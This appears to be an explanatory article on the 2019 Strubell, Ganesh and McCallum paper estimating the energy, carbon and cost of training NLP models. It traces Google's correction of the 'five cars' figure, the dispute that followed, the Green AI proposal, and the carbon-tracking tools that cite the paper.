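# How the Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum energy paper influenced Green AI and AI ethics

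## What the 2019 paper measured and recommended

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the electricity use, carbon emissions and financial cost of training the language models that then led natural language processing (NLP), the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. The paper appeared at that summer's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its best-known estimate is that a single Google experiment emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of CO2e, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

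Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum all worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Strubell, who uses they/them pronouns, was finishing a doctorate in McCallum's laboratory. McCallum was a senior figure in machine learning for text and a former president of the International Machine Learning Society. The three did not usually study energy. They wrote for other NLP researchers and took their measurements with free command-line tools that most of those researchers already had.

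In 2018 and 2019 the NLP models with the best scores were also the ones that used the most computing. Training them took racks of specialised chips running for days or weeks, whereas a decade earlier a researcher could train most NLP models on a laptop or an ordinary server. The chips were either GPUs, graphics processors that anyone can buy, or TPUs, which Google designs for itself and rents out. Strubell and colleagues picked four such models. The Transformer, from 2017, was a translation system whose design later language models borrowed. ELMo and BERT turned words into numerical representations that made other programs, such as question-answering systems, more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-2 was the largest of the four, with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

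Before the 2019 paper, nobody had estimated the carbon emissions from training language models. Two groups had measured the power draw of image-recognition networks in 2016, but they had not studied language models or calculated emissions and financial cost. Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña who was not involved in the research, told MIT Technology Review (2019) that neither he nor the colleagues he had discussed it with had thought the impact was so substantial.

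### From watts to pounds

The 2019 estimates cover only training, the process of fitting a model to data. They exclude chip manufacturing and inference, which is running the finished model to answer queries. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) write in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that most companies use more energy on inference than on training. They cite an NVIDIA estimate that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the machine-learning workload.

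Strubell and colleagues took the public code for each model, ran it with its default settings for at most a day, and repeatedly sampled the power that the processors and memory were drawing. For most of the models they used one NVIDIA Titan X, a desktop graphics card; for ELMo they used three of a similar kind. They did not train the large models to completion. For the length of a full run and the number of chips they relied on what the developers had published, or in the case of GPT-2 on what its developers had written on Reddit. The energy of a full run then follows from one formula:

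$$\text{kWh} = \frac{1.58 \times t \times (p_c + p_r + g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

Here $t$ is the training time in hours, $g$ is the number of GPUs in the original run, and $p_c$, $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the average power draws, in watts, of the main processors, the memory and one GPU. The factor 1.58 is the 2018 global average for power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At that average, cooling and other overheads add 58% to the computers' own consumption.

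The last step converts kilowatt-hours to pounds of CO2e by multiplying them by 0.954, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for an average American kilowatt-hour. Emissions per kilowatt-hour, known as carbon intensity, vary a great deal with place and time. The authors defended using the national average by arguing that Amazon, the largest cloud provider, drew on a similar mix of sources, with 17% from renewables, but their comparison also showed Google getting 56% of its electricity from renewables.

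For example, the Transformer's developers trained its larger version for 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs. That setup draws an estimated 1,515 watts, so the computers alone used about 127 kWh. Multiplying by 1.58 gives 201 kWh, and multiplying that by 0.954 gives 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of CO2e.

The power figure is the weak point because it came from a Titan X instead of a P100. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, later measured P100 systems directly and found that they drew 296 watts per chip, including memory, fans, networking and the host computer. Using the same 84 hours and almost the same PUE, they calculated 316 kWh. The 2019 energy estimate for this model was therefore about a third too low.

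### What the estimates showed

The table gives the paper's results. The lower price in each range is for cloud rental that the provider can cut off at any time, and the higher price is for on-demand rental.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | kWh | CO2e (pounds) | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (base) | 8 P100 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 26 | $41–$140 |
| Transformer (big) | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–$981 |
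| ELMo | 3 P100 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT (base) | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–$12,571 |
| BERT (base) | 16 TPU v2 | 96 | – | – | $2,074–$6,912 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | – | – | $12,902–$43,008 |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–$3,201,722 |
| Architecture search | 1 TPU v2 | 32,623 | – | – | $44,055–$146,848 |

The carbon column has gaps because Google had published no power figures for TPUs, and the authors chose not to guess. Strubell discussed those gaps four years later in *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2023), and stressed that the estimates applied to specific hardware at a specific carbon intensity.

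Of the single training runs, BERT had the highest estimate, at 1,438 pounds. The authors compared this to a flight across the United States, though their own figure for one passenger between New York and San Francisco was 1,984 pounds. The BERT estimate combines power that they measured with hours that NVIDIA had reported for its own BERT run, so it has the same weakness as the Transformer figure. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, some 850 times as much energy as BERT. In 2026 Mohammad Hajiesmaili, who works on low-carbon computing at the authors' former college, told UMass Amherst that the demand from AI was an order of magnitude greater than that of earlier digital infrastructure.

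Researchers make many attempts before they have a finished model, and the authors had unusually good evidence of this in their own logs. In 2018 Strubell, McCallum and others had built LISA, a system that analyses the grammar of sentences and works out who did what to whom, which won a best-paper award. Over 172 days the project ran 4,789 training jobs, most of them to try out hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a researcher fixes before training begins. Some jobs crashed within three minutes and others ran for nine days. Together they used 9,998 days of GPU time, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running nonstop for six months.

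Training LISA once cost about $5 in electricity and caused 39 pounds of emissions. Developing it cost $9,870 in electricity. At the paper's rate of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly 82,000 kWh, which caused 78,468 pounds of emissions, about 2,000 times as much as the single run. "Training a single model is the minimum amount of work you can do," Strubell told MIT Technology Review. It is hard to say how far the ratio applies to other projects, because LISA was one system from one laboratory and few others had released their logs.

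A researcher who adapts an existing model to new data falls between these extremes. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that this takes 24 jobs, or $1,238 to $4,205 in cloud rental for a model like LISA. Strubell later co-authored *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2023), on a related kind of adaptation. Fine-tuning, the further training of a ready-made model for a particular task, takes much less energy than the original training, but many more people do it, and more often.

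The largest number in the paper is instead based on a published neural architecture search, a method that automates the design of a network. A program generates candidate designs, trains and scores them, and alters the better ones to produce new candidates. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019), a paper from Google, described a search that began from the Transformer and went through 15,000 candidates, with training stopped early for more than 13,000 of them, and took 979 million training steps in total. So and colleagues also mentioned that 300,000 steps, a full training run for the smaller Transformer, took ten hours on one TPU.

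Strubell and colleagues built their estimate from those published numbers. Dividing 979 million by 300,000 gives the equivalent of 3,263 full training runs, or about 32,600 hours on a TPU. They had no power figure for the TPU, so they recalculated the search as if it had run on GPUs. They assumed each run would take 84 hours, the time the big Transformer had needed on eight P100s. That makes 274,120 hours, and at 1,515 watts the formula gives 656,347 kWh and 626,155 pounds of CO2 equivalent. They had neither run the search nor seen its logs, and Google researchers later showed that the result was far too high.

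The price estimates hinted at a problem, because the search cost over twenty times as much on GPUs as on the TPUs that Google had used. In discussing the cost, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum cited the lower TPU estimate of at least $150,000 for an improvement of 0.1 points in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Even that comparison is a little unfair to So and colleagues, who wanted efficiency as well as accuracy. One of their designs outscored the big Transformer with about 45% less computation.

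In the paper's opening table the search appears under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", an unlucky place for a procedure that trained 15,000.

### Three recommendations, mostly about access

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's first recommendation was that anyone who proposes a model for others to retrain should report how long training takes, what hardware it needs, and how sensitive the results are to hyperparameters. They did not ask anyone to report energy or carbon. A model that reaches a high score only after hundreds of trials is a poor choice for a group that can run only ten. Such reports could also expose unfair comparisons, in which researchers tune their own model at length and the rival model hardly at all. The field would need a standard measure of sensitivity and a measure of training work that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations until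 the model stops improving.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum argued at greatest length for fair access to computing. Most of the models they studied came from outside universities, and they thought that leaving such work to industry would harm the whole field. People with good ideas but no hardware would have to work on something else, and funding would go to groups that were already well funded. Groups that couldn't afford to buy machines would keep renting them from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

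As a remedy, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum proposed a shared computing centre for academics, paid for by a public funder such as the US National Science Foundation. They used the LISA project to estimate the cost. A server with eight GPUs sold for about $20,000, so the 58 GPUs that the project had kept busy would cost $145,000 plus electricity. Renting the same capacity on demand would cost up to $350,000, though at the cheapest interruptible rates it would cost about $103,000, less than buying. The argument for buying is that other projects can use the machines afterwards.

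Finally, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum wanted industry and universities to put more effort into efficient algorithms and hardware. Their most concrete suggestion concerned the search for good hyperparameters. Researchers commonly used grid search, which tries every combination on a list, although random sampling and Bayesian methods (which use earlier results to choose the next trial) find good hyperparameters in fewer runs. Software for these methods existed, but NLP researchers rarely used it. The three thought this was probably because it did not work well with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard toolkits for building neural networks.

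Much of "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" is about money, although the paper became famous for its carbon figures. Every row of the main results includes a dollar cost, even the three with no carbon estimate. The detailed breakdown of the LISA project gives costs only in dollars, and the conclusions do not mention the word "carbon".

### The 2020 revision

In 2020, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published a four-page version for a wider AI audience, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*. It kept the energy and cost estimates but changed the carbon conversion. Amazon now reported that half of its electricity was renewable, so they halved the factor from 0.954 to 0.477 pounds per kilowatt-hour. Estimated emissions fell to 719 pounds for BERT and 313,078 for the architecture search, or about the lifetime emissions of two and a half cars.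 The new factor was too low under their stated assumption that the other half of the electricity came from the usual mix of gas, coal and nuclear. The American average already included 17% renewable power, so the factor should have been about 0.57.

They also defended the PUE of 1.58. Many cloud providers reported averages below 1.2, but GPUs gave off up to 66% more heat than ordinary servers, so they had "split the difference". They added a fourth recommendation to the 2019 list, that researchers should pay attention to where their electricity comes from and should audit and report the carbon footprint of their work. The estimate for the search was still based on 274,120 hours.

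## The "five cars" figure in the press and Google's correction

The "five cars" figure had already spread far beyond NLP by the time Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum repeated the 274,120 hours in their 2020 revision. In June 2019, one of the three tweeted a table from the paper. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) traces the press coverage to that tweet, which people shared so widely that MIT Technology Review, Forbes and other outlets covered the paper. Strubell is a co-author of *Misinformation by Omission*, so its account is close to first-hand.

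The table compared NLP models with everyday sources of emissions, such as a car, which emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", it listed 192 pounds for the big Transformer and, on the next line, 626,155 pounds for "w/ neural architecture search". NLP researchers could be expected to know that a search trains thousands of candidates, but other readers could easily take the second figure for the emissions from training one model more carefully.

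Karen Hao's article in MIT Technology Review, published on 6 June 2019, opened by reporting that researchers had assessed the training of several common large models and found that "the process" could release over 626,000 pounds of CO2e, almost as much as five average American cars do over their lifetimes. Hao explained only further down that this number came from a "tuning process" called neural architecture search, and that without it the highest-emitting model, BERT, produced roughly 1,400 pounds. The opening figure was about 435 times that estimate. Hao also called the work a life cycle assessment, although Strubell and colleagues had left out the manufacture of the chips.

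Researchers made the same mistake. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found papers that mistook the search for the training of the Evolved Transformer, the model that Google's search had produced. According to those papers, training it took more than two million GPU hours (274,120 hours times eight chips). Patterson and colleagues also linked the 2019 estimates to a forecast in IEEE Spectrum that a future model would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

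Even people who knew the work well could misremember it. On Bender and Hanna's podcast in 2023, with Strubell as a guest, Hanna recalled that one training run had emitted about as much as a car does in its lifetime, but warned listeners that this was from memory. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles by searching Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Nine of them still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. By then the paper was almost six years old, and Google had published a correction four years earlier. The sample covers only articles about ChatGPT's energy use, so it doesn't show how common the claim was in AI coverage generally.

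### How 284 tons became 3.2

Patterson and colleagues published the correction in April 2021, in their paper on large neural networks. Seven of the nine authors worked at Google, including the three who wrote *The Evolved Transformer*, so the team had the details of the original search and a stake in the result.

They first rebuilt the 2019 estimate:

$$8 \times 979{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00028 \times 0.28553 \approx 626{,}155 \text{ pounds}$$

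The factors are the number of P100 chips, the number of training steps, the hours per step at the big Transformer's speed, and the pounds of CO2e per chip per hour under the 2019 paper's assumptions.

But So and colleagues had not searched with the big Transformer. They had used a proxy task, a smaller and cheaper version of the real training job, to compare the candidates. The proxy started from the base Transformer, which made each step 2.3 times cheaper. It also cut the batch size, the amount of text that a model processes in one step, from 32,768 tokens to 4,096. A batch of that size fits on one chip instead of eight. The same formula then gives a much smaller number:

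$$1 \times 979{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00012 \times 0.28553 \approx 33{,}544 \text{ pounds}$$

That is 15.2 metric tons, 18.7 times less than the original estimate, and it still assumes GPUs in an average American data centre.

Google had run the search on its own TPUs in Georgia. The TPUs needed 32,633 chip-hours where P100s would have needed about 117,500, and they drew 208 watts each, compared with the 189 watts that Strubell and colleagues had estimated for a P100. Together these differences cut the energy by a factor of 3.3. The data centre's PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58, which cut it by another factor of 1.4. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tons; the 2019 estimate was 88 times higher. Patterson and colleagues compared these emissions to those of three passengers flying round trip between San Francisco and New York.

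The search's lower emissions came from a smaller job, better chips and a more efficient building. Clean electricity contributed almost nothing, because the Georgia site's power emitted 0.431 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, about the same as the American average. Location was still the main theme when Google presented the paper to the press. Patterson told Kahn (2021), in *A.I.'s carbon footprint is big, but easy to reduce, Google researchers say*, that it was like the old joke about real estate: "location, location, location." Location did matter a great deal for some of the other models in the paper.

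The factor of 18.7 also depends on the 189-watt power estimate, which Patterson and colleagues kept for that step even though their own measurements of P100 systems averaged 271 watts. At 271 watts, the proxy search on GPUs would have emitted about 22 tons. The 2019 figure would then have been about 13 times too high for an ordinary laboratory, because the low estimate for power partly offset the far too high estimate for computing.

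Strubell and colleagues had almost exactly the right amount of computing in their TPU row for the search, which listed 32,623 hours, ten fewer than Google's figure. Only the GPU row used the speed of the big Transformer. If they had known that a TPU system drew 208 watts, their formula would have given about 10,200 pounds of emissions for the TPU row, or 8% of one car's lifetime total.

### Whether a search belongs on each model's bill

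Even if the search had emitted 284 tons, it would be wrong to add that amount to the emissions of every model trained afterwards. A laboratory runs a search once for a given kind of problem and set of possible designs, and then anyone can train the resulting design without repeating the search. For example, the Evolved Transformer came from a search on translation, but Google reused it for Meena, a chatbot. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to a supercomputer simulation that improves an LED light bulb, since nobody would add the simulation's full emissions to those of each bulb.

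Reusing the design can also save more emissions than the search produced. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training Meena with the Evolved Transformer instead of the ordinary Transformer saved 48.5 tons, about 15 times what the search had emitted. If the search had emitted 284 tons, the saving on Meena would have offset only a sixth of that. The total saving depends on how many people use the design, and Meena is the only example they worked out. They also mentioned designs that developers had copied more than 4,000 times, but those were image-recognition networks from other searches.

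According to the 2022 paper, training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer once takes 120 TPU hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms, so papers that attributed five cars' emissions to it were off by a factor of about 120,000. Those papers did overstate the emissions, but much of that factor comes from the choice of data centre. The 2.4-kilogram figure assumes a site in Iowa and subtracts the clean power that Google buys there. Without that deduction, the same run emits 14.3 kilograms and the factor falls to about 20,000. The search used about 250 times as much energy as one training run, while Patterson and colleagues put the difference in emissions at more than 1,300 times.

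Emissions from a one-time search still count toward the total for AI research, even if they don't count toward the total for each model. Strubell and colleagues had made a similar point using the logs of LISA.

### The dispute between Strubell and Google

The 2021 correction was polite. Patterson and colleagues credited Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum with "considerable effort" and agreed that the necessary details were scattered across several parts of the So paper. They thanked all three for their help and cited the mistake as a reason for researchers to publish their own energy and emissions figures. They also endorsed the 2019 recommendation to report training time and the number of chips. In 2022 they called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information".

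The tone had changed by 2023, when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-author of both papers, gave a keynote at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. In the slides, *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, Dean and Vahdat (2023) called the 2019 estimate an "example of misinformation in this space". They listed three errors: using the wrong hardware and data centre, using the full-size model, and failing to understand that a search is a one-time step. In 2021 Dean and his co-authors had blamed the popular press for that last confusion. Strubell and colleagues had put the search under an unfortunate heading, but they had described it as a search and estimated it separately.

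Strubell replied to Dean in a Twitter thread, objecting that Dean brought up the estimate at every opportunity, even where it was barely relevant. Strubell had written the paper as a graduate student and considered the estimate "completely reasonable" given the information available in 2019. Strubell argued that Google's numbers were more accurate mainly because Google had proprietary data, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres.

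The arithmetic does not support that last claim. Carbon intensity made almost no difference, and the proxy task, which So and colleagues had described in print, accounts for 269 of the 281 tons by which the estimate was too high. Only the remaining factor of about five required data that Google alone had. The claim that the mistake was reasonable is easier to accept. To avoid it, a reader had to combine the model size, batch size and number of chips from different sections of the So paper, which even So and colleagues conceded was difficult. However, the price gap between the GPU and TPU rows might have prompted a second look.

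Strubell's more serious complaint was that Dean and Patterson, both far more senior, had tried to manipulate a junior researcher to protect their own or their company's reputation. Strubell had joined Google part-time in 2020 and wrote that dealings with the two men were "quite unnerving" and contributed to the decision to leave. The thread gave no details of those dealings. On the podcast, Strubell added that Google had wanted feedback on the 2022 paper and some involvement in it, and that early drafts had read like an "angry takedown" of the 2019 paper and of *Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models that cited it.

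Dean had a fair reason to keep correcting the number, because journalists and researchers kept repeating it. But "misinformation" is a harsh word for an estimate whose authors had stated their assumptions and left blanks where they had no data. Strubell thought the argument over an old figure distracted people from newer and much larger models.

### Models that did emit more than five cars

Patterson and colleagues' own 2021 paper contains some of the best evidence for that view. They calculated the emissions of five recent language models, which Strubell had suggested adding, and found that training one of them, OpenAI's GPT-3, had emitted 552 tons, nearly twice the disputed figure.

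| Training run | Energy (MWh) | CO2e (metric tons) | Car lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | 656 | 284 | 5 |
| Architecture search, Google's figure | 7.5 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| GShard-600B (Google) | 24 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| T5 (Google) | 86 | 47 | 0.8 |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | 179 | 72 | 1.3 |
| Meena (Google) | 232 | 96 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 1,287 | 552 | 10 |
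| Gemma family (Google) | – | 1,248 | 22 |
| Llama 3 family (Meta) | – | 11,390 | 199 |

The last column uses the 2019 paper's figure for a car. Luccioni and colleagues collected the Gemma and Llama 3 figures from the developers' own reports, and each covers a whole family of models rather than a single run. For GPT-3, OpenAI supplied power measurements, but Patterson and colleagues had to assume the average US carbon intensity.

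Size alone does not explain the differences. GShard-600B has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but emitted less than a hundredth as much. It is a sparse model, which means it uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text.

The 2019 estimate was still wrong about the search, but these figures change what is misleading about the "five cars" claim. Luccioni and colleagues point out that most AI training still emits far less than five cars, and that the smallest estimate in the 2019 paper was 26 pounds. However, developers have recently reported emissions for the first training of a large language model that typically exceed those of five cars. As with the architecture search, few organisations can afford such training and many people reuse the result.

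### The forecast that emissions would shrink

Patterson and colleagues' 2022 paper makes a more cautious argument than its title suggests. They predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall within the decade if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. In their Transformer example, better choices in all four areas between 2017 and 2021 cut the emissions from training a model of the same quality by a factor of 747.

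They also measured machine learning's share of Google's energy use during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time it was between 10 and 15%, which they took as a sign that efficiency was keeping up with demand. But Google's total energy use grew from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so at a constant share its machine learning would have used about a quarter more energy in 2020 than in 2019.

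In *How we're minimizing AI's carbon footprint*, a Google post from April 2021, Patterson wrote that training the company's most demanding models had taken less than 1/200th of a percent of its electricity. That figure counts only a handful of finished runs. In the version of the forecast published in the magazine *Computer*, Patterson (2022) and his co-authors attributed about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy to inference. The remaining two-fifths would be 4 to 6% of all the energy Google used, or roughly 600 to 900 gigawatt-hours in 2020, enough to train GPT-3 about 500 to 700 times.

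On the podcast, Strubell objected that the 2022 paper did not support its title. If training becomes cheaper, people may do so much more of it that total energy use rises, an effect economists call Jevons's paradox. Strubell thought the Google researchers seemed unaware of it. They had raised the possibility in a footnote to their 2021 paper, where they judged it a better risk than continuing to use inefficient models, but they did not account for it in the forecast.

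Google later disclosed that its data-centre emissions had risen by 13% in 2023, and cited the "AI transition". Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, reported an onstage interview in which Dean said that critics were blaming AI for the growth of data centres in general, of which AI was "a very small portion right now but growing fast". This is hard to reconcile with a share of 10 to 15% at Google three years earlier, unless Dean meant data centres worldwide. The 13% figure cannot settle the argument over the forecast, because it combines training with inference and all other data-centre work at Google. Patterson and Dean have since studied the environmental impact of serving AI to users, as co-authors of Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*.

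Figures for individual models test the forecast more directly, but only partially, because the total also depends on how many models people train. These figures are mixed. GLaM, a sparse model that Google trained in 2021, outperformed GPT-3 with about one-fourteenth of the emissions. But Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for the initial training of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025. That is 2.7 times the energy used to train GPT-3 and more than five times the disputed estimate for the search.

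## Green AI, carbon-tracking tools and reporting rules

Strubell and the Google researchers disagreed about a great deal, but both wanted researchers to publish how much computing their models take. In July 2019, a month after the Strubell paper and well before Google's correction, Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle went further. In *Green AI*, they proposed that the field judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. Communications of the ACM published a version of the paper in December 2020.

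The paper "Green AI" defines "Red AI" as research that gets better results by using massive computing power. It defines "Green AI" as research that produces new results without increasing the amount of computation, and ideally while reducing it. The paper describes Red AI as valuable but too dominant, and argues that reviewers should give credit for efficiency so that people without large budgets can still publish at leading conferences.

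### The cost of a result

Schwartz and colleagues summed up the cost of a machine-learning result in one relation:

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

Here $R$ is the result, $E$ is the computation needed to process one example, $D$ is the number of examples in the training data, and $H$ is the number of experiments run to choose the hyperparameters. Suppose a team switches to a model that needs twice as much computation per example, trains it on ten times as much text, and tries 20 hyperparameter settings instead of five. The total computation rises by a factor of 2 × 10 × 4, or 80.

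Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the relation leaves out the number of passes through the data and assumes that every experiment uses the same amount of computation. LISA's 4,789 jobs, for example, emitted only about 2,000 times as much as a single training run, presumably because many crashed or stopped early.

Each of the three factors also brings diminishing returns. Schwartz and colleagues cited evidence that a steady gain in accuracy requires exponential growth in model size or the amount of data. For example, moving from the image-recognition network ResNet to its successor, ResNeXt, took almost 35% more computation and improved accuracy by 0.5%.

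"Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences to see how much the field cared about efficiency, and noted what each paper's authors presented as their main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers at ACL (the NLP conference where Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum presented their work), 80% at NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% at CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers aimed at efficiency. The share was 55% at NeurIPS, because many papers there prove how fast an algorithm converges, and a paper could count towards both goals. The percentages fit a sample of 20 papers per conference, so one paper would change a result by five percentage points. That is enough to show that ACL authors favoured accuracy, but too few papers to rank the conferences.

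### What Green AI took from the 2019 paper

Schwartz and colleagues called the 2019 paper "important" on their first page. They cited it for the carbon footprint of NLP models and for the argument that rising costs keep people out of research. They also cited it as one of the few full accounts of the experiments behind a published result, which had "surprised the community". They did not repeat the "five cars" figure.

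Schwartz and colleagues took their main evidence for the trend from a 2018 estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI that the computing used to train leading models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They opened their abstract with this estimate and reprinted OpenAI's chart. Their evidence on diminishing returns came mostly from image recognition, and their proposal to report accuracy at different computing budgets came from their own earlier work. They took evidence about carbon and money from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's 2019 paper, but they could have made most of their argument without it.

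Both papers also suggested counting arithmetic operations, but Schwartz and colleagues cited earlier research on efficient networks for the idea, so the overlap is not evidence of influence.

### Counting operations instead of carbon

Schwartz and colleagues chose to measure FPO, the number of floating point operations needed to produce a result. *Green AI* did not ask for carbon figures. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to reduce carbon emissions, but thought they were a poor basis for comparing research because the same experiment emits different amounts depending on the place and time of day. Electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters is independent of hardware, but models use their parameters in different ways. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations. FPO can be calculated from a model's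 design by adding up its additions and multiplications, so two laboratories with different machines should get the same answer.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that FPO leaves out memory use and that a model's operation count also depends on how well it is programmed. A more serious problem is that operations do not all take the same amount of energy. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, measured the electricity that a range of image-recognition models each used over 50,000 rounds of inference. FPO explained 99.9% of the variation in energy use among versions of a single design, VGG, but only about 8% across different designs. They also cited a network in which one type of operation made up 3% of the arithmetic but 83% of the training time.

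Manufacturers' ratings do not solve this. Patterson and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's V100 GPU can in theory do 1.5 times as many operations per watt as Google's TPU v3, but in their measurements on large language models, the TPU did twice as many as the GPU. FPO is a good way to compare the sizes of similar models, but it is a weak substitute for a power reading when estimating electricity use.

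### How the tracking tools work

Henderson and colleagues suspected that researchers rarely reported energy or carbon partly because the figures were tedious to collect. Between 2019 and 2020, several groups released free tools to make collecting them easier. All multiply energy by carbon intensity, as Strubell and colleagues had done, but they obtain the two numbers differently.

*Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplest carbon-tracking tool, a web page called the ML Emissions Calculator. A researcher enters the type of chip, the hours of training, the cloud provider and the region. The calculator looks up the chip's rated power and the carbon intensity of the local grid, which in North America ranged from 20 grams per kilowatt-hour in Quebec to 737 in Iowa. It works for experiments that finished long ago, but it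 assumes the chip ran at its rated power.

Green Algorithms is also a web page, and it covers any kind of computing. *Green Algorithms* (Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye, 2020) added terms for memory and for how hard the processor works, and a multiplier for repeated runs. Lannelongue and colleagues used the tool to calculate that a particle-physics simulation emitted 49 kilograms per experiment, or 544 kilograms for the whole study, which tested 11 energy levels. They also found that running another simulation on 60 processor cores instead of 15 halved the running time but doubled the emissions.

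Henderson and colleagues' experiment-impact-tracker is software that runs alongside an experiment and reads power use from sensors in the processors and the GPU. It divides that power among programs according to their activity, so a program responsible for 25% of the processor's activity is assigned 25% of its power. In California, it also checked the grid's carbon intensity every five minutes. Experiments there emitted about a third less carbon by day than by night because of solar power.

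Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) designed Carbontracker to measure the energy used in the first epoch, or pass through the training data, and predict the rest, so that users can stop a run that would emit too much carbon. In tests on medical images, its energy predictions were off by 5 to 19%. They also found that the GPU used only 50 to 60% of the energy, so a tool that counts only GPUs will miss much of the total.

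CodeCarbon came out in December 2020 and is still in use. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, it samples power every 15 seconds. If it finds no sensor for the main processor, it estimates the power from the model number, and if it cannot read the GPU, it leaves the GPU out. If it cannot determine the location, it uses the world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 20 times the figure for Vermont, and does not record this in the results file. It also assumes a PUE of 1.0, meaning no energy for cooling, unless the user changes the setting. Experiment-impact-tracker assumes 1.58, so it would report 158 kWh for computing that CodeCarbon would report as 100 kWh.

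### Whether the tools grew out of the 2019 paper

Nearly all the people who built these tools cited the 2019 paper, though not always as their reason for building them. The table includes Energy Usage Reports, a small package from Haverford College that preceded CodeCarbon.

| Tool | Year | Use of the 2019 paper in the founding text |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Usage Reports | 2019 | Names it as a motive for recent interest in energy use |
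| ML Emissions Calculator | 2019 | Cites it in the first paragraph as a conversation to continue |
| experiment-impact-tracker | 2020 | Cites it as evidence of the problem; adopts its PUE and energy method |
| Carbontracker | 2020 | Reviews it as notable earlier work |
| Green Algorithms | 2020 | Cites its estimates; objects that users must monitor their own power |
| CodeCarbon | 2020 | Not mentioned in the press release; opens one partner's launch post |

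The 2019 paper's influence is clearest in experiment-impact-tracker. Henderson and colleagues took their default power usage effectiveness (PUE) from the paper and described their energy formula as a per-program version of its method. Anthony and colleagues, by contrast, began with OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure and linked the growing interest in AI's environmental impact to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel. Lacoste and colleagues cautioned that the large models in studies like the 2019 paper were not necessarily typical of what most researchers train.

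Some researchers changed the paper's claims when they cited it. In *Energy Usage Reports*, Lottick, Susai and colleagues (2019) cited it and *Green AI* for the view that reporting energy and emissions is the "gold standard". Neither paper had set that standard, and Schwartz and colleagues had argued in *Green AI* against using carbon for comparisons. Lannelongue and colleagues wrote that designing and training translation engines could emit between 0.6 and 280 tonnes. The lower figure appears to be the estimate for BERT, which is not a translation system, and the higher one is the estimate for the architecture search.

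Mila's press release, *Top AI Experts Create CodeCarbon* (2020), lists the tool's developers as Mila (a research institute in Montreal), Haverford College, Boston Consulting Group and the software company Comet. Mila had already produced the ML Emissions Calculator and Haverford had produced Energy Usage Reports, so the 2019 paper influenced CodeCarbon at least indirectly. Comet's announcement, *Introducing CodeCarbon, an Open Source Tool to Track the CO2 Emissions*, began with the paper's figure of 626,155 pounds of emissions but attributed it to GPT-2, a model for which the paper gave no carbon estimate. CodeCarbon's *Motivation* page now cites Lottick and colleagues instead.

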